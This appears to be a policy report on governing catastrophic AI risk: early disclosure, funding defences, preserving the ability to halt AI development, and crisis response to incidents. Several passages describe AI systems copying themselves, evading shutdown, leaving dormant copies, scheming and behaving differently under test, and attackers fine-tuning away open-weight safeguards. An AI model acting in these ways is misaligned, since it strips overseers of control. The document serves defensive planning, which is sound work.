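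Defenders can learn what a model can do from disclosure, and staged access lets them use it before the public can. Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged access for all frontier systems, partly because the developer can watch how early users behave before it admits more. Publishing a model's weights rules out this gradual release. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish the weights of advanced models only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. No common standard requires this, so one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

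### What researchers should have ready

In May 2026 researchers, company staff and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to revise a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. The 2025 list had covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems in use. The participants added society's resilience as a fourth area because the growing number of incidents had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough.

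They gave only a few items a timescale of months. They wrote that better tests of dangerous capabilities might become critical within several months. They also considered the coming months crucial for governments preparing for AI-enabled terrorism, and for work on the cyberthreats that followed Mythos. They reported that scientists broadly expected models with hacking ability similar to Mythos's to spread and cause disruption within months, and they thought a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years".

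Tests of open-weight models have to assume that users will remove the safeguards, so a model's refusals are weak evidence of what an attacker could do with the same weights. Testers should fine-tune the model for harm, by training it further on dangerous material, and then measure what it can do. Few developers do this. Even a careful test shows only the minimum an attacker could do, because a real attacker may find a better method. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to harmless tasks, and that standard tests often miss the change.

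Researchers also want safeguards that survive such tampering. The most promising method so far is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 researchers removed text about biological hazards, and the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models given safeguards after the main training. "Unlearning", which tries to suppress knowledge a model already has, resists tampering much less well. The best versions withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a small obstacle for a determined attacker.

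Nobody yet knows which capabilities developers can remove by filtering training data. Filtering seems better suited to biology, where a model needs particular facts, than to hacking, which draws on general coding skill that no developer will filter out. Filtering also protects only the models of companies that use it. The Singapore participants thought competitors could easily share filters for weapons material, since no developer gains from training on it.

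Defensive tools need early investment as well. Before AI that finds software flaws became widespread, two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, were funding work to harden infrastructure against it. Bernardi and colleagues cite this as an example of what early information makes possible. The goals on the Singapore list include AI that favours defenders and faster ways to deliver repairs once someone has found a flaw.

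An agreed list can save time after a warning, because funders already know which projects researchers think are necessary. But the participants did not all agree on how to rank the projects. They also judged that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. If so, the developers needed new research less than they needed a stronger reason to use those methods.

### Paying before the danger is visible

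Governments tend to underfund defences until people can see the danger. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. They also cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of the money spent on climate change, though nobody knows what the right share is. Defences against an AI threat that no one has yet experienced are even harder to fund.

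Early disclosure helps, because a test result can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. In 2024 the US congressman Ted Lieu told *Politico* that being "scared of frontier models" was not enough for legislation, and that he would need to know what the threat was. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) takes another approach, appealing to national advantage by presenting resilience as a core part of a competitive AI strategy.

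The Institute for Progress, the US think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues, recommends starting with measures that governments are unlikely to regret. It wrote its five tests for policies on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. A measure should:

1. target only AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
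3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

The third test meets the funding problem most directly, because officials can justify such a measure without first agreeing about the future of AI.

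One of the institute's proposals, Operation Patchlight, is a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in open-source software with frontier AI. Operators of critical infrastructure would get AI security tools and free computing power. The plan restricts no AI development, so it passes the first test, and it puts existing AI to wider use. It is worth having even if AI progress stalls, since criminals already exploit such flaws. Repaired open-source code is available to everyone, so cautious companies lose nothing. The fifth test is the hardest to pass. The plan creates no regulator, but the few companies whose models search the code would learn of weaknesses in national infrastructure before anyone else. The government would need rules on who sees the findings and how soon the companies must report them.

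The institute also wants Congress to require companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen their customers and orders. The aim is to prevent a pandemic, which would clearly be a serious and irreversible harm. Screening may delay some legitimate research, but it doesn't restrict AI models, and it also guards against attacks planned without AI. A legal duty would stop careless American suppliers from undercutting careful ones, but customers could still buy from foreign suppliers that do not screen. This is a weakness under the fourth test and a reason to seek the global screening that the Singapore participants wanted. The law should define dangerous orders narrowly, because it would give the state some control over who may buy DNA.

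Both proposals do fairly well on the five tests, but the tests do not cover whether a measure will be ready in time. Another of the institute's projects would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into a programming language that rules out whole classes of flaws, with a target date of 2030. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues thought the United States had about four months before Chinese organisations could widely deploy a model like Mythos. Work that takes years can still protect against later models, but planners should check each measure against the timing rule as well as the five tests.

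Better defences could also reduce the need to slow AI down. Fist and colleagues argue that the US government might not have needed to restrict the use of Mythos if computer systems had been highly secure and defenders could have repaired new flaws quickly. AI companies that dislike such restrictions therefore have a commercial reason to help pay for other people's security.

Biology is the hardest case for this view, because the attacker may keep the advantage however long defenders prepare. Fist and colleagues accept that biological attacks are cheaper and quicker to launch than the defences against them, and benefit more from AI. Attackers mostly lack knowledge, including the practical skill of making an experiment work, and AI can increasingly supply it, whereas defenders are short of factories and equipment.

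Much of the attacker's advantage is in speed and cost, which is a strong reason to build defences early, so that defenders don't have to act faster than the attacker. Stockpiled respirators and cleaner air in buildings can protect people from a pathogen that nobody has seen before. Someone with perfect instructions for making a pathogen may still need to order the DNA, and screening can stop them. But if a single successful attack could kill millions of people, halving the number of attempts or the damage is not enough. Where no adequate defence is possible, O'Brien and colleagues would use the early warning to limit the development or spread of the capability, which requires someone with the power to make developers stop.

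## Keep the ability to stop AI development

Researchers at the nonprofit MIRI doubt that anyone will find an adequate safeguard in time against the worst risk, a loss of control that ends in human extinction. Backups and stockpiles would not help after extinction, and voluntary pauses bind only the companies that make them. The researchers want governments to build the means to stop frontier AI development everywhere before anyone has decided to do so.

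Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use "off switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide. They favour a halt that could last decades, until researchers know how to build AI that is both safe and more capable than people. But they accept that governments do not want a halt now, so they mainly ask them to "preserve the option to halt". They argue that people who think extinction is unlikely can support this too, since building the switch does not commit anyone to using it, and the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism.

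They reject three alternatives. They expect light regulation to let companies race and powerful models get out, and doubt that defences could make up for this, because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against. A US government project to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would set off an arms race. A balance in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's projects might slow development, but it could also lead to war.

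These verdicts depend on their view that making such systems safe could take decades. If it turns out to be easier, a long halt is harder to justify. The case for keeping the option to halt is broader. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the US government should take over building human-level AI, but its design for such a project includes rules for pausing the work and a team to develop ways of verifying an international agreement.

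### What a halt would involve

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett asks whether governments that wanted to restrain AI later would still be able to. Barnett assumes a regime taken from a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

The treaty limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It forbids training with more than 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and sets no restrictions below 10²². The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set it cautiously low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

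To enforce these limits, governments would gather AI chips in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside these centres. An H100 running at half its rated speed for low-precision arithmetic does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly train a forbidden model.

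Governments would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people train it outside the monitored sites. Each state would let others check its compliance, because none would keep to the restrictions for long if it suspected a rival of secretly breaking them.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett describes 15 ways in which this regime could become unworkable, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

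| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Existing chips spread too widely to track; chipmaking spreads too widely to track | Operators get round the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training across many small sites; failure of research limits | |
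| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; a released model can run and spread by itself | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical change | AI companies' influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules |

Most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres. But a halt could fail if enough chips for one large training run were hidden, even if they were a small share of the world's total. Smuggled chips are hard to find because they leave no formal records. Barnett cites a March 2026 criminal case over $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips diverted to China. Legal sales spread chips too. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.

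The limits on training stop working if people learn to train one model across many small sites. A hundred clusters of 16 chips, if they could work together without losing efficiency, would reach the upper limit in a week. Better algorithms also weaken the limits. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. A model that now needs 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit, would need only 10²², the lower limit, after about four years at the slowest rate or a little over one year at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits, which is why the regime restricts research as well as chips.

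Barnett considers most of the political obstacles easier to undo, because governments can change their minds about inspections but cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. A war between the United States and China would be an exception, since it could rule out negotiation for years. The ratings are judgements, and Barnett puts no probabilities on the 15 pathways.

### Why a halt has to come before the model

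Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could directly cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help to develop another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Inspectors trying to find a secret training run can look for a very large data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. To stop people from using an existing model, they would have to find clusters the size of a cupboard, which a 16-chip limit might not catch. Governments would then have to monitor even small clusters and check what people were doing with them.

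Deleting the model does not solve this, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training puts copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof records, someone might recover the weights from physical traces such as a chip's power use, and the developer is in the best position to do so. A country that had destroyed its model therefore could not convince a rival that it had done so, and the rival would then have a reason to keep its own.

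Releasing a model makes it harder to contain, since nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. A model that could copy itself to new machines and avoid being shut down would be harder still to contain. Barnett cites a report by RAND, a US research organisation, on extreme countermeasures such as shutting down the internet and using high-altitude explosions to create electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded.

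### What governments would do now

Barnett asks for five measures, none of which stops AI development, and describes their present costs as relatively small.

Governments would look for stockpiles of chips and act against smuggling. They would require new chips to confirm their location securely to work. They would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, and those buyers would rent computing over the internet instead. Universities and start-ups that now own their chips would then depend on a few large cloud companies and have to trust them with their data.

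Export controls on chipmaking equipment would keep production in a few places, where governments can count new chips as they leave the factory. Equipment makers would lose sales, and countries that want their own chip industry would have to do without one. The world's chip supply would also remain vulnerable to a war or an earthquake near the existing factories.

Barnett wants public funding for research into how to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one. This research costs little compared with the consequences of not having it. If states do not trust the monitoring, their last resort is to switch the chips off and let rivals inspect them, which would also end the use of AI systems that everyone considers safe.

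Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, their safety incidents and their stocks of chips, and the law would protect employees who raise concerns. This measure probably has the smallest drawbacks of the five, and it would also support the early-warning system that O'Brien and colleagues designed. Finally, the United States and China would begin to exchange information, for example on the locations of their main data centres and on what their unreleased models can do. The drawback is that each side would be telling its rival what to attack or copy.

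*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) listed 35 measures and rated whether the technology for each existed. It found that 15 faced no technological obstacle, 12 needed significant work and 8 lacked a working prototype. Most of the measures that were ready, such as shipping records, data centre inspections, espionage and whistleblower protection, are familiar from other fields. The eight without a prototype included chips that report their own location or enforce rules on their use. A government could have started a halt in 2025, but it would have needed many inspectors and would have had trouble letting harmless work continue.

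One plan avoids much of this by stopping the production of advanced AI chips worldwide. Chip factories are large, expensive and fragile, and rivals can confirm from satellite images and electricity use that one has closed. But the chips already in use remain, so the plan achieves less the later it starts. In 2025, forecasters expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years.

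Barnett and colleagues also consider emergencies, such as an AI system running out of control. If it is confined to data centres, a government that knows which ones can shut it down fairly easily. If it has spread to personal computers, Barnett and colleagues do not know whether anyone could shut it down, even by cutting off parts of the electricity grid. Governments can partly prepare by requiring online services to check that their customers are human, and by installing circuit breakers that keep a failure from spreading through stock markets or power networks.

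### A ban in Congress and a compact for the G20

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

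The bill has not become law. The Los Angeles Times reported that it faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to Common Dreams (*Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026).

The bill's definitions are broad. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it bans systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models lied to their users, so this clause might apply to products now on sale.

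The new department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Its officials could watch a company erase its servers, but according to Barnett, they could not show that no copy was left. The summary provides for export controls and international agreements but does not mention chip tracking, which MIRI's researchers would want in place before a ban.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues give this objection some support, estimating that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pact between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. President Trump opposes any such restraint, and told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage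 superintelligence".

Britain has made a milder proposal, the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for on 30 November. Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None of these principles limits training or provides for a halt, though the reporting and independent checks would give governments some of the visibility Barnett wants.

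The compact is still a proposal. AISI is to publish draft standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham hopes leaders will agree on the compact at their Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He admitted the world could not wait that long to act, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

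### Whether the option is cheap

The five measures may well be as cheap as Barnett suggests, but they mostly deal with chips and diplomacy, where Barnett rates the damage as reversible or difficult to reverse. The pathways Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse are better algorithms, new kinds of AI and the three involving dangerous models, and all of them could continue with the five measures in force. Better reporting would help governments notice that a dangerous model was coming, but they would still have to stop it.

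Barnett accepts that a regime which permits even one catastrophically dangerous model may fail to preserve the option to halt. The definition of such models includes those that substantially help to develop dangerous successors, and leading companies are trying to build models that automate AI research. To prevent this, governments would have to restrict much of these companies' most important work now, which would already be a large part of a halt.

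Some existing models may already count as dangerous. Barnett would let people go on using existing systems because they are not catastrophically dangerous. But METR estimated in November that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress considerably. If models that speed up research this much count as dangerous, governments would have to monitor use from the start, which is the more burdensome case. Barnett and colleagues at MIRI argue, however, that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might not work at all.

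### Abuse, retaliation and inspection

Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would significantly expand international government authority over AI. The measures include tracking where important researchers are and whom they work for, and monitoring their computers. A government could use the same powers against critics or commercial rivals. Barnett and Scher concede that an off switch could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that careful design and shared enforcement can reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues think the danger is smaller than on the present course. But Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in a bad regime as middling for both the off switch and light regulation. The draft treaty's governing council would also begin with only two members, the United States and China, so other countries would have little reason to see control as shared.

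Governments might also resist chips that stop working unless they confirm their location, because these give considerable power to whoever controls the confirmation. A government that feared being cut off would have a reason to fund its own chip industry, which would make the supply chain less concentrated. Barnett's proposals for diplomacy and reciprocal information sharing might lessen this fear, but they depend on trust that does not yet exist.

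Barnett writes that, in extreme cases, states might have to use military force to stop a treaty violator. Barnett responds to the worry that leaders would not dare by arguing that anyone alarmed enough to restrain their own country's AI would probably follow through. That makes the threat more credible, but the other side might still strike back. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states deter each other by threatening sabotage, and a treaty that relied on force would share some of that risk.

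Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections. Under them, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, which shows that hostile powers can agree to inspections when they fear the alternative more. But missiles are large and can be counted, while AI inspectors would have to confirm that there were no hidden chips or secret research at sites a state may not want to open. Satellite images, electricity use and sales records would help them find chips but would be much less useful for finding research. Barnett concedes that leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today, and expects them to become more willing if they come to see a race as catastrophic. By then, more chips will have spread and algorithms will have improved.

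### An unknown deadline

No one can say when governments will lose the ability to stop AI development, and they might find out only afterwards. Barnett admits that no one knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could start a chain of dangerous successors. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because a clear signal may never come or may come too late.

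A measure to preserve the option is worth its cost, C, if

C < p × q × H,

where p is the chance that governments will one day want a halt, q is how much the measure raises the chance that the halt works, and H is the harm that a working halt would prevent. With invented figures of 10 per cent for p, 1 percentage point for q and $10 trillion for H, a government could justify spending up to $10 billion. If H is human extinction, almost any positive q will do, which is why the argument persuades people who share MIRI's fears.

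Most of the uncertainty is in q, which is zero if the point of no return has already passed and negative if a measure drives chipmaking into countries that would never join a treaty. A large H cannot make up for a zero or negative q. This favours measures that would be useful even without a halt, such as incident reporting, action against smuggling and knowing which data centre to switch off in an emergency. Limits on who may own chips are harder to defend, because much of their value depends on a halt that governments may never want or be able to enforce.

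The measures that pass this test take time to put in place, which is another reason to start early. Barnett would add location tracking only to the next generation of chips, so existing chips would remain in use without it. A government that waited until it wanted a halt would have to find the chips without tracking through sales records, inspections and intelligence work.

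## Build general capacity to respond to a crisis

A government that has spent years preparing to halt AI development may first face a different emergency, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or an engineered virus. Some emergency planning specialists think nobody can predict which AI risk will arrive, or in what form. They want governments to prepare functions useful in many crises, such as finding out what has happened, putting someone in charge and ordering a company to switch a system off.

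The timing rule is a reason to start before any warning, since loss of control inside a company may come without one. A government can't pass a law or recruit a team overnight, but it can use the laws and teams it already has. It can prepare these without knowing which threat is coming.

### The pandemic Britain planned for

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The pandemic that came was caused by a coronavirus, which people could spread without symptoms. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that British planners had not anticipated this, which made the response ineffective. Officials were right to expect a pandemic but prepared for too specific a kind. Asking people to stay at home once they feel ill does little if they have already infected others, whereas the capacity to test millions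 of people would be useful against many viruses.

Preparing for more kinds of virus would not have solved every problem in the response to COVID-19. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper for the think tank Chatham House, describes the worldwide response as improvised. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, governments competed for vaccines, and many people distrusted the experts. More than 7 million deaths were officially recorded, and estimates of excess deaths run from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Governments managed the financial crisis of 2007–08 better, partly because they could give more power to existing institutions.

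Mengesha and colleagues blame a habit they call "predict-then-act". Officials estimate how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, then prepare for the risks that rank highest. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the basis for the register, leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away and risks with less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year.

These limits keep the list manageable, but a two-year horizon is too short for defences that take longer to build. If a defence takes five years to build and the threat is four years away, work is a year late, yet the threat will not enter the assessment for another two years. Applying the likelihood floor requires estimating a probability, which nobody can do well for something that has never happened. Some forecasts put extreme AI risks far above the floor, so whether they qualify depends on which forecasters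 officials believe. The register currently treats AI as a long-term influence on other dangers, not as a possible emergency.

Britain has a second process that depends less on prediction. Its National Capabilities Assessment examines 23 things the government should be able to do in an emergency, and in 2026 officials had critics challenge the results for the first time. The assessment has no set of AI scenarios to test these capabilities against. Mengesha and colleagues designed their method to produce such a set.

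### From scenarios to response capacities

The method is a form of capability-based planning, which defence planners have used for decades. Planners imagine many different crises, work out what a government would have to do in each, and invest in the abilities that matter most across all of them. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 response capacities, each defined as a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "compute" (the chips and data centres that AI runs on).

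Their scenarios, just under 30, cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberthreats. They choose the scenarios for variety, not likelihood. For each class of risk, they set three axes in advance, each with two values. The axes for cyberthreats are whether anyone intends the harm, whether a few people or many have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts alone or a person approves the decisive step. This gives eight combinations for each class. The team looks for a scenario to fit each combination and prefers the more severe if it finds several.

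Declaring the axes lets outsiders see what the team left out, though it does not remove bias, since a different team would choose different axes. Mengesha and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without declared axes. In the 2000s, the US government derived a national list of response capacities from 15 scenarios, and the list was skewed towards terrorism because 12 of the scenarios involved it.

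Raters then take one capacity and one scenario at a time. They begin with three yes-or-no questions, called gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capacity?
- Deployable (D): could a competent government improvise it in the time available?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because there is no realistic substitute?

If the capacity is not applicable, raters leave the other ratings blank. Otherwise, they also score it from 1 to 3 on two scales. Effectiveness (E) ranges from making no noticeable difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (X), the harm done by the response itself, range from financial and operational costs alone to damage that lasts for years or falls on people the crisis barely threatened. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe, or 3 for a threat to humanity's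 existence.

To turn the ratings into priorities, a government has to choose a rule. A no-regret rule favours capacities that help in many futures without doing severe harm:

no-regret count = number of scenarios in which A = yes, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2.

An insurance rule favours capacities that nothing else can replace in the worst crises:

insurance count = number of scenarios in which N = yes, E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2.

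Suppose a government is considering the power to make cloud companies suspend computing services. In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers, and officials cannot tell which accounts it is using, so they would have to shut down whole data centres, including some that hospitals depend on. In another, a criminal gang rents computers for a long campaign against small businesses, and the police know which accounts it uses. In a third, someone has already used an AI system's advice to make and release a virus, so switching off computers no longer helps.

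| Scenario | A | D | N | E | X | S | No-regret | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies itself | yes | no | yes | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gang rents computers | yes | yes | no | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Virus already released | no | – | – | – | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Count | | | | | | | 1 | 1 |

The power scores one under each rule, for opposite reasons. It is moderately useful against the gang and does little damage, but the police have other ways to respond. It is indispensable against the escaped model but very damaging. Neither score includes deployability, which shows what the government must prepare in advance. The police could get a court order against the gang during a long campaign, but nobody could work out how to shut down data centres safely in the hours after an escape.

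A tool that traced the model to particular accounts would let officials spare the hospitals. If that lowered X to 2 in the first scenario, the no-regret count would rise to two. But the ratings would not reflect this gain, because raters assess each capacity as if the capacities that improve it did not exist. This makes ratings easier to compare but leaves out the value of building two capacities together.

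### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capacities. The research team did the ratings itself, with at most two for each capacity.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising the government's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. If this held in a full study, a government could start work on coordination before deciding how much risk it would accept. The exception was a rule that counts only capacities able to change the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that rule in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use met it in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capacity.

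The pilot also suggested that governments could improvise more easily in some crises than in others. The gap between what was needed and what a competent government could produce on the spot was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, compared with 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberthreats. This is plausible, because health and cybersecurity agencies already exist, while no agency has ever had to recapture an AI system.

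Loss-of-control scenarios also required the most capacities at once. In some, the team judged as many as 12 of the 13 indispensable, and it concluded that a government with only some of them might in effect be unable to respond. Even if a government had all 12, and each worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all 12 would work together only 28 per cent of the time. For the whole response to work nine times in ten, each capacity would have to be more than 99 per cent reliable.

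But the figure of 12 depends heavily on how strictly the raters interpreted "necessary". An official in a real crisis might manage with a slower or cruder substitute. No state has ever used most of these capacities against an AI system, so the ratings for effectiveness are informed guesses. The ranking also depends on the choice of scenarios. Each counts equally, so adding several more cyberattacks would favour capacities that work against them. Mengesha and colleagues call the results illustrative. In a full study, several raters would assess each of about 1,800 pairs of capacity and scenario. So far, the researchers have shown that a small team can carry out the procedure, but they have provided little evidence about which capacities a government should buy.

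Two of their recommendations cost very little and are sensible whatever a full study finds. A government should name a lead institution for each type of crisis, and it should check what working contacts it has with developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators. But the method does not determine when officials should act, so they also need a plan for using the capacities they have.

### Detecting an emergency and declaring one

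Most detailed planning so far concerns loss of control. A July 2025 RAND review, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025), found no agreement on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Governments depended largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, though a model may behave differently in a test than in use. A second RAND paper, from October 2025, outlined how to begin a response plan. It focused on institutions and governance, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026).

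Since then, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has proposed seven indicators for organisations to monitor. They include deception, manipulation of users and "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate.

Employees may notice such behaviour before any official does. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith et al., 2024), an early US study, describes a scenario in which a company's new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Some employees fear for national security but do not know whom in the government to tell, or whether anyone would take them seriously. The paper therefore proposes a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise AI emergencies, regular government interviews with employees, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. It also recommends formal plans for particular scenarios, since the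 US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks at the time.

Once an incident is reported, someone has to decide whether it is an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) has since set out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Officials first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether it falls within the scheme's scope. Three kinds of event then trigger escalation immediately: AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. For other incidents, officials consider whether several share a cause, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, whether it is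 reversible, and whether a near miss has revealed a wider weakness.

The immediate triggers follow an international health rule under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. A developer may see that its model has given someone help with a weapon but not see what that person does next, so officials who wait for proof of harm may lose the only chance to prevent it.

Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents. Five led to full escalation, two led to an alert, and three were discarded. Grouping related cases proved important. At its peak, the chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. No single image met the severity threshold, but the images together led to escalation.

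The criteria can discard a case before investigators know whether AI was involved. Indian authorities had disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the plot failed the first criterion and never reached the immediate trigger for weapons. Investigators may need weeks to establish what part AI played, so a plan should keep such a case open until they have ruled AI out. The test is also limited because the researchers both designed the criteria and judged the incidents.

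Someone still has to apply the criteria. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. Governments have not settled this, and it is hard to settle during a crisis, when each government may prefer to blame another.

### Containing the system and recovering

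Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to AI systems that work against the people trying to stop them. In an accident, many systems might compete for electricity or trade shares faster than anyone can follow. Disconnecting them from each other ends the problem, so automatic circuit breakers are a suitable response. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers to halt trading during a crash, and companies and regulators could build similar ones for AI now.

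A hostile system adapts to each measure against it, so officials need a series of stronger measures and someone with the authority to order each one. Gruetzemacher's series starts with closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, then moves to shutting down networks and data centres. The last resort is to cut off electricity and other critical infrastructure, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail at any level if the system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that paused its tests after a "kill switch" did not stop a rogue agent.

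Most of these measures also need legal authority. Wilkinson and colleagues want contingency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. These would let governments demand data from companies quickly, impose temporary restrictions and call on foreign partners. Courts and strict transparency rules would limit the powers, partly to prevent the abuses that opponents of emergency powers fear. Wilkinson and colleagues also want teams of technical experts from allied countries, based in the existing network of AI safety institutes, to help officials work out what had happened.

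Even after a hostile system is stopped, it might have left dormant copies on ordinary devices that could restart when the networks come back. Gruetzemacher therefore puts "threat neutralization" between containment and recovery. This is the hardest stage to plan, since nobody may be able to prove that the last copy is gone. The people in charge would have to decide how much doubt to accept before restoring power and communications, while each day without them did more harm.

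If hospitals have backup power and countries have reserves of food and medicine, officials can keep networks off for longer. Gruetzemacher expects that they would also be more willing to order a shutdown. People who want to build defences against cyberattacks and pandemics would stockpile many of the same reserves.

Exercises are the cheapest way to find gaps in such a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response.

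### What governments have in place

China's Emergency Response Law covers every stage of an emergency in four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines call on companies to prepare for emergencies, monitor their systems continuously, act quickly when incidents occur, and review their response afterwards.

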